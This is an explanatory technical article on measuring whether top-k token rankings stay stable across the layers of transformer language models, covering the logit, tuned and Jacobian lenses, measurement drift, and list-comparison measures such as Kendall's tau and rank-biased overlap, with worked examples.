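# Do top-k token rankings stay stable across the layers of transformer language models, and how can that be measured?

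## Reading a model's prediction at every layer

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. It computes each prediction in a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer produces an internal state. Researchers can translate these states into ranked lists of candidate continuations and check whether the candidates that rank highest halfway through the network also rank highest at the end. This comparison is useful for studying how a prediction forms and for early exit, the practice of stopping the computation before the last layer and using the prediction available at that point.

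### Tokens, logits and top-k lists

Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and may split words in unexpected ways. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that lets non-experts look inside language models, reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". A ranking of tokens is therefore not quite a ranking of words, and experimenters need a rule for ranking names that span several tokens. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that yield to a majority, takes the first token of each content word in a name and uses the best rank among them.

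At every position in the text, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a score, its logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If z(a) is the logit of token a, then

```
p(a) = exp(z(a)) / (sum of exp(z(v)) over all tokens v)
```

A higher logit always means a higher probability, so sorting tokens by logit or by probability gives the same ranking. The softmax denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels in the ratio of two probabilities: p(a)/p(b) = exp(z(a) − z(b)). The difference z(a) − z(b) is the margin between the two tokens. Token a is about 1.1 times as probable as token b at a margin of 0.1, and about 12 times as probable at a margin of 2.5.

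A top-k list consists of the k tokens with the highest logits, in descending order. The ranking usually covers the whole vocabulary, but some experiments rank only a few chosen tokens. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) sort only the logits of the four answer letters in a multiple-choice question. A letter can rank first among those four while thousands of other tokens have higher logits, so ranking first in such an experiment is a weaker result than ranking first in the full vocabulary.

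### The residual stream

Inside the model, each token position carries a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the largest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the vector has 1,600 entries. It starts out as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token at that position, and every layer then adds something to it:

```
h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))
```

Here h(l) is the vector after l layers, and f is what the next layer computes, which differs between layers because each has its own learned weights. In each layer, an attention block gathers information from the vectors at this and earlier positions and adds the result to the position's vector. A feed-forward block then processes the updated vector and adds its own result. (The formula leaves out f's dependence on the vectors at earlier positions.) *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues,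 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

Two operations turn the last vector into logits. The final normalization brings the vector to a standard size. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two common versions. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm, which models such as Llama 2 use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

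```
Norm(h) = g ⊙ h / rms(h)
```

where g holds the learned weights and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The output matrix W_U then supplies one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalized vector, meaning that one multiplies matching entries and adds up the products.

The simple update rule no longer fits every model exactly, though *GHC* (2026), a paper about alternatives to it, still describes it as the backbone of modern language models. The developer's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 61 layers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The model carries four parallel streams of 7,168 entries each, and learned matrices mix them at every layer. Getting a ranking from the middle of such a model first requires choosing a method for merging the four streams.

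### The logit lens

The model itself applies W_U only at the end, but nothing in the arithmetic prevents one from applying it earlier. A readout, or lens, is any procedure that turns the residual stream at one layer into scores over the vocabulary. The logit lens is the plainest of them, because it reuses the model's own final normalization and output matrix:

```
logits(l) = W_U · Norm(h(l))
```

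*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the logit lens from the model's full computation. The model's output is W_U · Norm(h(l) + everything the later layers add). The logit lens sets those later additions to zero, so its list at layer l is the one the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. At the last layer nothing is omitted, so the lens must reproduce the model's output exactly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, checks this for every prompt. The check takes little compute and can catch mistakes such as normalizing twice.

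For a model with RMSNorm and no offsets, the formula also gives the exact condition for two tokens to trade places. Let w(a) and w(b) be their rows in W_U, and let u = g ⊙ (w(a) − w(b)). The margin between them at layer l is then

```
z(a) − z(b) = u · h(l) / rms(h(l))
```

Because rms(h(l)) is positive, dividing by it changes the size of the margin between two tokens but not their order, which depends only on the sign of u · h(l). The next layer adds u · f(h(l)) to this value, so token b overtakes token a at the layer whose contribution outweighs the lead a has built up. If that lead is tiny, almost any contribution in b's favour is enough. Once the residual stream has grown large, the same addition changes the margin less because it is divided by a larger rms(h(l)).

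The method comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist, which applied it to the 48-layer GPT-2 as the model processed part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones. After "model with 175", the top candidate was "million" at some layers and a comma at later ones, but the text has "billion". The plots left out the learned weights g, which are part of u, and leaving them out can change the order of two tokens.

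The post also recorded the rank of the model's final top token at each layer. In most cases, the set of likely tokens had narrowed sharply by the middle layers, though the order of the top candidates could still be wrong. In one of the exceptions, "plasma" ranked low until the last few layers, even though the sentence called for repeating it and the phrase leading up to it had already appeared word for word.

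These observations come from a handful of passages, and the post explains why the logit lens could have failed. A network could rotate its vector at every layer and still compute the same final output, which would make the intermediate lists meaningless. This is less likely when each layer adds to a shared vector, but it is still possible. The logit lens works poorly on several later models, and researchers have designed other readouts that can give a different list from the same state.

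### A small example

Suppose a model has four layers and a vocabulary of only five tokens, and the prompt is "She put the kettle on and made a cup of". With invented numbers, the logit lens might give these scores:

| After layer | tea | coffee | cocoa | soup | the | Top-3 list | Margin of first over second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.1 | the, tea, coffee | 1.1 |
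| 2 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | coffee, tea, the | 0.1 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 | tea, coffee, cocoa | 0.1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | tea, coffee, cocoa | 2.5 |

At layer 3, "tea" overtakes "coffee" as the leading token. The layer raises "tea" by 1.2 and "coffee" by 1.0, which turns a deficit of 0.1 for "tea" into a lead of 0.1. The leading token is 1.1 times as probable as the other both before and after the swap, so anyone who tracks only the leading token will record a changed prediction even though the probabilities of the two tokens remain close. The change in third place is much larger, with "cocoa" moving from 0.7 behind "the" to 1.9 ahead of it.

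The list does not change between layers 3 and 4, but the probabilities do, with "tea" rising from 46 to 90 per cent.

The top-ranked token can change late in real models too. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran with philosophy students, one participant gave Llama-3.1-8B a series of word pairs (man and woman, king and queen, actor and actress) that ended with "pilot" and a blank. "Steward" ranked high in the middle layers, and "co", presumably the start of "copilot", ranked first only at the final layer.

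### Three different questions

"Is the ranking stable?" can mean at least three things:

- Does the list persist from layer to layer for one prompt? This is depth stability.
- Does the list persist at one layer when someone rewords the prompt? This is wording stability.
- Has the underlying state, the vector h(l), stopped changing?

A second prompt with much the same meaning, "She boiled some water and poured herself a cup of", shows how one kind of stability can occur without the other. The scores are again invented, and the table leaves out layer 1.

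| After layer | Top three, kettle prompt | Top three, water prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | coffee 3.1, tea 3.0, the 1.9 | coffee 3.3, tea 2.9, the 1.8 |
| 3 | tea 4.2, coffee 4.1, cocoa 2.6 | coffee 4.3, tea 4.0, cocoa 2.5 |
| 4 | tea 6.9, coffee 4.4, cocoa 3.0 | coffee 6.1, tea 4.9, cocoa 2.8 |

Each prompt gives the same list after layer 3 and after layer 4. For the kettle prompt, all three places have layer 3 as their saturation layer, the earliest layer from which a place keeps its token to the end. For the water prompt, only third place settles that late, since "coffee" and "tea" already hold the first two places after layer 2. However, the two prompts have different tokens in first place after layers 3 and 4. After layer 2, the prompts give identical lists, but both lists change at the next layer. A model can thus have depth stability without wording stability, and vice versa.

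The margins show how close the rankings are, which the lists leave out. After layer 3, "tea" leads by 0.1 for one prompt and trails by 0.3 for the other, so the disagreement looks like noise. After layer 4, it leads by 2.5 for one and trails by 1.2 for the other, so neither ranking is a near tie.

The lists give even less information about the state. A readout is a fixed calculation, so the same state vector always yields the same scores. For the kettle prompt, the scores changed between layers 3 and 4, so the vector must have changed too, even though the list did not. This is expected because five tokens allow only 60 ordered lists of three, while the vector can vary continuously. A huge range of vectors must therefore share each list.

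Even identical scores would not prove that the state had stopped changing. If a layer adds an exact copy of the stream to itself, the vector doubles in length, but normalization removes the extra length and every logit stays the same. A layer can also write in directions that barely affect the logits computed with W_U. Elhage and colleagues found that the embeddings and the output matrix mostly interact with a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the others free to carry information that later layers can turn into a prediction.

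In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, the top token in a layer's list was a poor guide to what the remaining layers would do with the state. At the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the list after layer 20 had "France" first and "Paris" third. When the researchers copied that state into the same layer of a second run, on the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's final prediction for that prompt changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

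If the vector stays the same from some layer to the end, so does the list, provided that the readout is the same at every layer. A single layer that adds nothing does not meet this condition, because the next layer has different weights and may change the vector considerably. A nearly constant vector does not guarantee a constant list either, since a shift of 0.2 was enough to swap "tea" and "coffee". Even if the vector has stopped changing for the kettle prompt, the water prompt may end at a different vector with a different list. A state that further processing leaves unchanged is a fixed point, and to find one, researchers have to compare the vectors, not just the lists.

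## How the choice of readout changes the ranking

The same internal state can give different rankings, depending on how one reads it. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK and applied two lenses to the same vector at layer 26. One lens ranked "London" first, while the other ranked the Chinese word for London, 伦敦, first. The researchers had built both lenses the same way, except that they fitted them on texts in different languages.

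A token ranking depends on both the hidden state and the readout used to decode it. A poor readout can change the top-k list between layers even though the prediction stays the same, or leave the list unchanged while the model is still computing its answer.

### Why the logit lens misreads early layers

The logit lens treats an intermediate vector as if it were the final one. This works if the vector already encodes the prediction in the directions that W_U reads. In early layers, the vector still mostly represents the token at its own position, and its information about the next token may lie in other directions, which later layers convert into the ones W_U reads. Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable logit-lens predictions before layer 21 of the 32-layer GPT-Neo-2.7B. The method also failed on BLOOM, an open multilingual model.

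He and colleagues give an example of such a failure, listing the top token at each layer of Qwen3.5-2B for the input "It was the best of times". At layer 0, before any processing, the top token at each position was the input token itself. At the word "best", the top token was "damn" at six of the seven layers from 3 to 9, and the correct continuation, "of", ranked first only at layer 24, the last layer.

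A meaningless list can also be very stable. In Ministral-3-8B, a 34-layer model, the logit lens gave the fragment "Krie" as the top token at every layer from 8 to 21 for both "Monday", the first word of a list of weekdays, and "The", the first word of a prompt that begins "The Eiffel Tower". The two words have little in common here except their position, so the fragment probably reflects something about first positions rather than a prediction. Top-token stability across those fourteen layers would still be perfect, as would agreement between the two prompts.

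The opposite error may occur at the end of the Eiffel Tower prompt, after "is located in the city of". "Paris" ranked first from layer 25 to layer 31, a run of underscores replaced it at layer 32, and "Paris" returned for the last two layers. The saturation layer is therefore 33, not 25. The logit lens alone cannot show whether the model's prediction changed at layer 32 or whether that layer added information for later layers that happens to give underscores a high score.

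### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a learned correction before the final normalization:

```
logits(l) = W_U · Norm(A(l) · h(l) + c(l))
```

Here A(l) is a matrix and c(l) is a fixed vector, and each layer has its own pair. If A(l) is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and c(l) is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens. In the largest GPT-2, each layer's A(l) contains 2.56 million learned numbers.

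Training leaves the model itself unchanged. The target, as Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe it, is the model's own final distribution, and the training procedure minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between that distribution and the lens's:

```
KL(p, q) = sum over all tokens v of p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))
```

where p(v) is the probability of token v at the last layer and q(v) is its probability under the lens at layer l. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens predicted text substantially better than the logit lens and came closer to the final distribution.

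Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured the gap on newer models. They trained lenses of this kind on 226 million tokens for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used Hit@k, the share of positions at which the model's final top token is among the lens's top k tokens at a given layer. They divided each model's depth into three phases, based on how the directions that matter most to the trained lens shift from layer to layer.

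| Phase (average share of layers) | Logit lens, Hit@1 | Trained lens, Hit@1 | Trained lens, Hit@5 divided by Hit@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (20%) | about 0.01 | rises from 0.20 to 0.35 | 1.74–1.87 |
| Second (59%) | 0.03–0.10 | rises to about 0.56 | falls |
| Third (21%) | 0.30–0.50 | rises further | 1.2–1.5 |

On the two 32-billion-parameter models, the trained lens already ranked the model's final top token first, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, at about 20 per cent of positions after layer 1. Elsewhere the paper gives this figure as 28 to 33 per cent. The logit lens almost never ranked that token first until the last phase. Using the logit lens alone, one would conclude that the prediction appears abruptly near the end, whereas the trained lens shows it rising gradually from the start.

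Lombardo and colleagues conclude that information about the next token is present from the earliest layers in a form that the unembedding matrix W_U cannot decode. They may well be right, but a lens can get part of its Hit@10 score without any information about the prompt. Gupta and colleagues report that the ten most frequent tokens make up about 34 per cent of the final predictions of Pythia-6.9B, an open research model. A lens that always returned those ten tokens would therefore reach a Hit@10 of about 0.34 on that model.

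Something similar may be happening in early layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the network, the matrix A(l) was effectively the identity, and without c(l) the tuned lens gave almost the same output as the logit lens. Its early advantage came entirely from c(l), which is the same for every prompt and so cannot reflect a particular prompt's content. This is consistent with Gupta and colleagues' finding that frequent tokens appear at the top of early tuned-lens lists. The same test on Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 would show how much of the layer-1 score depends on the prompt.

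### How matching the output can make a ranking look settled

More generally, the training target can make a ranking look stable too early. Suppose an early state shows only that the next word will name a hot drink, and that in such cases the model ends up almost certain of "tea" 60 per cent of the time and of "coffee" 40 per cent of the time. Average KL divergence is lowest when the lens outputs the average of the final distributions, so a well-trained lens gives "tea" about 0.6 and "coffee" about 0.4 in every such case. In the cases that end with "tea", first place will look settled from that layer on, although nothing in the state yet favours "tea" over "coffee".

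In the extreme case, the readout at each layer could be the rest of the model. Every layer would then give the final top-k list, so the ranking would be perfectly stable across depth by construction. The tuned lens is far less flexible, since it can only apply a matrix and add a vector, but its training also pushes each layer's list toward the final one.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the choice of lens changed the ranking on a two-step question, where the model had to identify the planet Mars and then answer "red". With the tuned lens, "red" was the top token from 38 per cent of the way through Sonnet 4.5. With their own lens, the top token changed across the layers from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The top token under the tuned lens settles before the model has finished the intermediate step.

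The tuned lens is still useful for early exit, where the goal is a good guess at the model's output, but it is a poor choice for deciding whether the model has finished computing.

### The Jacobian lens

The lens that gave "color", "Mars" and "red" is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the model's final vector changes when one number in an earlier vector changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many contexts:

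```
J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t') / ∂h(l, t)
logits(l) = W_U · Norm(J(l) · h(l))
```

The average is over positions t in a text, all positions t' from t onward, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers took the derivatives of the second-to-last state instead, because including the last layer sometimes added noise. If J(l) is the identity matrix, the result is again the logit lens.

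Averaging over contexts separates a state's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one particular sentence. Including later positions also matters because a state often holds information that the model uses several words later.

The Jacobian lens and the tuned lens both multiply the state by a matrix, but the tuned lens gets its matrix from a regression between early and late states, while the Jacobian lens uses a derivative. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic commissioned, explains the difference with a model that has just processed the name Michael Jordan. The regression picks up whatever tends to accompany "basketball" by the last layer, including facts that later layers have yet to look up. The derivative describes the effect of a change too small to trigger those lookups, so it stays closer to what the state contains now.

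The tokens that the Jacobian lens reads out need not predict the next token. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". It switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write, only in the final layers. When they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits instead, "orange" was the top token across a range of layers at the same place in the sentence.

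With the Jacobian lens, a stable ranking can therefore mean that a concept stays in use, even if it won't be the next token. The long run of "orange" is an example, since the next token was never going to be "orange". The change from "nine" to "seven" reflects progress through a sum rather than uncertainty about the output. A saturation layer measured with this lens mostly shows when the network shifts to producing its next token. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens's agreement with that token stays near zero in the early layers, rises slowly through the middle and jumps only in the last few.

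Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the lens finds directions that the model uses. On the two-step questions, removing the Jacobian-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the corresponding direction given by either of the other lenses. But they found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at matching the model's next-token distribution through most of the network.

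### Two attempts to reproduce it

In an independent test, the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium, with a practical tie at the other. The experimenter used 60 prompts and compared the rank each lens gave to the model's own final top token. In GPT-2 small, the median rank stayed between 1 and 43 at every layer with the logit lens. With the Jacobian lens, it was in the thousands at early layers and reached about 5 to 38 only in the last two.

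Refitting on 150 texts instead of 30 gave much the same result, with a median rank of about 11,000 at the first layer and still about 400 at the ninth, in a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. Leaving out the first positions of each text helped more, cutting the average early rank from 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens still performed better everywhere.

The Jacobian lens's low score on the next token is roughly what Gurnee and colleagues reported for it. At layer 9, the lens was also worse at predicting each of the following five tokens, by 8 to 9 units of log probability, a factor of at least 3,000 in probability. This second result is harder to explain because the lens is supposed to capture that kind of information. However, GPT-2 is small and old, and the logit lens works unusually well on it, so the failure may not generalize to larger models.

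The logit lens's good ranks also came partly from favoring common tokens. Its final step adds to each token's score its own constant, which tends to be larger for frequent tokens. Removing these constants worsened the logit lens's median rank at the earliest layer of GPT-2 small from 43 to 910.

A second attempt, on the much larger Qwen 3.6 27B, mostly succeeded. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* describes how Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia and the review's writer fitted the lens on 25 texts of 128 tokens, leaving out the first four tokens because their vectors were unusually large. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and misspelled words. The review also counts word association as a success, despite poor scores on a hard test. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported.

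The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, and the review lists experimenter error and a weaker model as possible reasons. On questions that required two factual steps, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so that test did not show that the lens had found a separate intermediate step. Overall, the results support using the lens on large recent models, but not assuming that it will reveal every kind of intermediate result.

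### The effect of the fitting texts

J(l) is an average over a set of texts, so it depends on the texts chosen. He et al. fitted Jacobian lenses on 100 texts in each language, applied them to the same states on 80 prompts, and counted how often the top tokens differed.

| Model and comparison | Prompts with different top tokens, across four layers |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B, English against Chinese | 64–100% |
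| Ministral-3-8B, two fits in the same language | 1–10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, English against Chinese | 51–80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, English against German | 29–80% |

The two fits in the same language used separate sets of texts, so their disagreement shows how much the lens varies by chance. Lenses fitted in different languages disagreed far more at every layer tested. Tripling the number of texts on Qwen barely changed this disagreement, so a shortage of data does not explain it. The effect also appears in a lens based on regression instead of derivatives. English and Chinese versions of that lens, which is related to the tuned lens, disagreed on 24 to 94 per cent of prompts.

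For 39 of the 80 prompts on Qwen, the most common script across the tested layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. Each lens could therefore be consistent across layers and still contradict the other. Gurnee and colleagues obtained English tokens while a model processed a Chinese prompt and took this as a sign that the intermediate computation happens in English. The Qwen result weakens that inference, because fitting the lens on English texts could also produce English tokens.

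Many of these disagreements are between words with similar meanings. To compare meanings instead of words, He and colleagues broke each row of W_U into a sum of directions, called features, that many tokens share. For example, a feature for cities can contribute to the scores of both "London" and 伦敦. Because a token's score is a dot product with its row, the score is the sum of one contribution per feature, a constant offset and a small remainder. The dominant feature is the one with the largest contribution, positive or negative, to the top token's score.

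When *Sparse Readout Prism* first appeared, its abstract described the dominant feature as stable across lenses, and an accompanying note reported a match on 77 of 80 prompts. The paper's fuller comparison found less agreement. English and Chinese Jacobian lenses had the same dominant feature on 26 to 78 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and layer, with the lowest agreement at the earliest layer tested. Where the top tokens differed, the dominant feature still matched in 44 per cent of cases on Qwen and about 60 per cent on Ministral. Differences in vocabulary therefore explain part of the disagreement between the lenses, but a good deal of it remains.

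### Measurement drift

Fitted lenses raise a further difficulty because each layer gets its own correction. With RMSNorm and no offsets, the order of two tokens under the logit lens depends on the sign of u · h(l), and u is the same at every layer. The other lenses replace h(l) with a corrected vector:

```
logit lens:     sign of  u · h(l)
tuned lens:     sign of  u · (A(l) · h(l) + c(l))
Jacobian lens:  sign of  u · (J(l) · h(l))
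```

If a layer adds nothing, so that h(l+1) = h(l), the token order cannot change under the logit lens. It can change under the other two readouts, because their correction changes between layers. As an invented example, let the state be (1.0, 0.9) at both layers, and let "tea" rank above "coffee" when the dot product of the corrected state with u = (1, −1) is positive. If the first correction leaves the state unchanged, the product is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 and "tea" leads. If the next correction multiplies the second entry by 1.2, the product is 1.0 − 1.08 = −0.08 and "coffee" leads.

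In *SemRF*, Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of measurement drift can be mistaken for computation. They say that a claim about movement across layers needs coordinates that stay comparable between layers, and that recalibrating the readout separately at each layer does not provide them. They propose using the same reference tokens, called anchors, throughout the analysis and checking two sources of error.

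The first error concerns whether writing a token into the stream and reading it out again gives back the same amount. Let the columns of a matrix E be the vectors that represent the anchors, and let the columns of U be the directions that read them out. If U transposed times E is the identity matrix, adding one unit of "tea" raises the reading for "tea" by one and leaves the reading for "coffee" alone. The size of the departure from the identity is ε. The second error comes from the part of the state that no combination of anchors can represent, r(l). If m(l) lists the true amounts of the anchors in the state, then

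```
error in a measured step ≤ ε · (‖m(l)‖ + ‖m(l+1)‖) + ‖U‖ · (‖r(l)‖ + ‖r(l+1)‖)
```

where the bars denote the size of a vector or matrix. With ε = 0.05, amounts of total size 10 at both layers and no remainder, the bound is 1.0. A measured step smaller than that could be entirely drift.

The bound is useful only when the remainder is small, and the remainder may be large. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 Jacobian-lens directions explained at most a tenth of the variation in a state beyond what random directions explained. If a small set of anchors covered the state no better, the remainder would have about 95 per cent of the state's length, and the second term would be much larger than most real movements.

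A fixed readout can also be inaccurate, as it was in the early layers of GPT-Neo. If the model changes how it stores information from layer to layer, a fixed readout will misread some layers. A correction that changes across layers can be appropriate, because the same vector can lead to different outputs depending on how many layers remain. A partial safeguard is to measure the same run with both a fixed and a fitted lens and be suspicious of changes that appear in only one of them.

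### When two lenses agree

If two lenses rank tokens a and b in the same order, the state lies on the same side of each lens's dividing line between the tokens, so the order does not depend on which of the two corrections is used. Agreement is stronger evidence when the lenses differ more. Two Jacobian lenses built from separate sets of English texts agreed on at least 92 per cent of prompts on Ministral, but they have the same method, language and output matrix, so they would share any error that comes from these.

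All three lenses automatically agree at the last layer, because they approach the model's own output there. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Sonnet 4.5 the three converge over the final few layers, while hardly any of their top tokens match in the first third of the network. The useful comparisons are in the layers between these, where the lenses agree less often than at the end. He and colleagues fitted the Jacobian lens and the regression-based lens on the same English texts and found that they gave different top tokens on 92 per cent of prompts at layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B and on 49 per cent at layer 29.

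Similar lenses can still give different top-k lists. Between about 38 and 58 per cent of Sonnet 4.5's depth, the average cosine similarity between the directions that the Jacobian lens and the logit lens assign to the same token rises from near zero to about 0.7 (1 means the same direction). However, their top tokens still rarely match in this range. Disagreement between lenses is therefore weak evidence that the state is unstable, especially when the margins are small.

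Even complete agreement between readouts would not show that later layers use the information in the list. Testing that requires an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and the Jacobian lens gave "Soccer" just before the model named one. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction in the state for the "Rugby" direction and let the remaining layers run, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's top five in 88 per cent of trials.

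## Measures for comparing lists of top tokens

Once a lens has produced a top-k list at each layer, a stability claim still needs a number for how similar two lists are. Several measures exist, and they can rate the same pair of lists very differently because each leaves something out. Consider two lists of five tokens:

```
A = (a, b, c, d, e)
B = (b, a, c, f, d)
```

A could be the top five tokens at one layer and B the top five at the next. From A to B, the first two tokens swap places, d moves from fourth to fifth, f enters the list and e drops out.

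### Shared tokens and their order

The simplest measures count the tokens that the lists have in common:

```
overlap at k = |A ∩ B| / k          = 4/5 = 0.80
Jaccard      = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|    = 4/6 = 0.67
```

For lists of equal length, Jaccard similarity equals overlap / (2 − overlap), so each measure can be calculated from the other. Two lists that share half their tokens have an overlap of 0.5 but a Jaccard similarity of 0.33, a difference that is easy to miss when comparing numbers from different papers.

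Neither measure takes order into account. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) point out in *Comparing Top k Lists* that this kind of comparison treats two top-10 lists as very close even when one is the exact reverse of the other. In the kettle example, the list was "the, tea, coffee" after layer 1 and "coffee, tea, the" after layer 2, so the overlap is 1, the maximum, even though the order is reversed.

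Kendall's tau measures order. It goes through every pair of tokens and counts the pairs that both lists put in the same order (C, for concordant) and those they put in opposite orders (D, for discordant):

```
tau = (C − D) / (C + D)
```

A and B share four tokens, which form six pairs. Only a and b change order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, which equals the Jaccard value only by coincidence. Tau ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

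This version of tau leaves out e and f. It also gives a swap at the top of the list the same weight as a swap at the bottom. When two top-10 lists share only two tokens, tau can only be 1 or −1, and when they share one or none, it is undefined. A tau computed on shared tokens is therefore of little use unless the overlap is reported with it.

### Tokens missing from one list

A token's absence is informative too. Since e is not in B, it must rank below all five of B's tokens. Fagin and colleagues use this to extend Kendall's method to every pair of tokens that appears in either list, with a penalty for each disagreement:

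- If both tokens are in both lists, the penalty is 1 when the orders differ and 0 otherwise.
- If one list has both tokens and the other has only one, the missing token counts as the lower of the two. The penalty is 1 if that contradicts the first list.
- If each list has a different one of the two tokens, the penalty is 1, because each list puts its own token ahead.
- If one list has both tokens and the other has neither, their order in the second list is unknown, and the penalty is a number q between 0 and 1 that the experimenter chooses.

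For A and B, three pairs incur a penalty: a and b, which appear in opposite orders; d and f, because f is ahead of d in B but absent from A; and e and f, because e is only in A and f is only in B. The distance is 3. With q = 0, the maximum distance for five-token lists is 25, when the lists share no tokens.

The same paper also extends Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each token moves, by putting every missing token at place k + 1. For A and B, the moves are 1 for each of a, b, d and e, 0 for c and 2 for f, which gives 6 out of a possible 30. Fagin and colleagues proved that the two distances stay within constant multiples of each other for every k, so choosing between them matters less than deciding to count missing tokens.

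These methods were designed for search engines, where nobody outside the company can see the full ranking. A language model scores its whole vocabulary, so an experimenter can look up whether f ranked sixth or thirty-thousandth in A's layer. However, computing tau on the full rankings would mostly measure the order of tokens that the model will almost never produce, because 50,000 tokens form about 1.25 billion pairs, of which only 45 lie within a given top ten.

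### Rank-biased overlap

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) deals with missing tokens and gives the top places more weight. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced it for rankings that are incomplete or have only some members in common. It computes the overlap at every depth d, from the first place alone to the first two and so on, and takes a weighted average:

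```
RBO = (1 − p) · sum over d = 1, 2, 3, ... of p^(d−1) · overlap at d
```

The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top. With p = 0.9, the five visible places of A and B give:

| Depth d | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap at d | 0/1 | 2/2 | 3/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| Weight | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.066 |

Multiplying each overlap by its weight and adding the results gives 0.278. Two identical five-token lists would score only 0.41, because the first five depths carry 41 per cent of the total weight. The other 59 per cent (0.9 to the fifth power) belongs to depths beyond the end of the lists. The usual remedy is to extrapolate by assuming that the overlap at the last visible depth, here 0.8, continues forever. The score is then 0.278 + 0.59 × 0.8 = 0.751.

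RBO must be higher than 0.278, because the four shared tokens remain shared at every greater depth. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the lower and upper bounds on RBO. For A and B, the lower bound is 0.488, if no further tokens match, and the upper bound is 0.869, if the lists match completely from depth 6 on.

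Extrapolation can hide a lot. The next table compares A with B and with the reverse of A, (e, d, c, b, a). It shows the two distances from Fagin and colleagues as similarities, where 1 means the lists are identical and 0 means they have no items in common.

| Measure | A and B | A and its reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap at 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's tau on shared tokens | 0.67 | −1.00 |
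| Pair penalties, q = 0 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Footrule | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| RBO, p = 0.9, extrapolated | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| RBO, p = 0.5, extrapolated | 0.47 | 0.15 |

With p = 0.9, RBO barely distinguishes a few small changes from a complete reversal. The reversed list contains the same five tokens, so its overlap at depth 5 is 1, and the extrapolation applies that perfect score to 59 per cent of the weight. A smaller p or a longer list avoids this. With 50 places instead of five, the unseen depths carry about 0.5 per cent of the weight at p = 0.9. Reading 50 places from a language model takes almost no extra compute.

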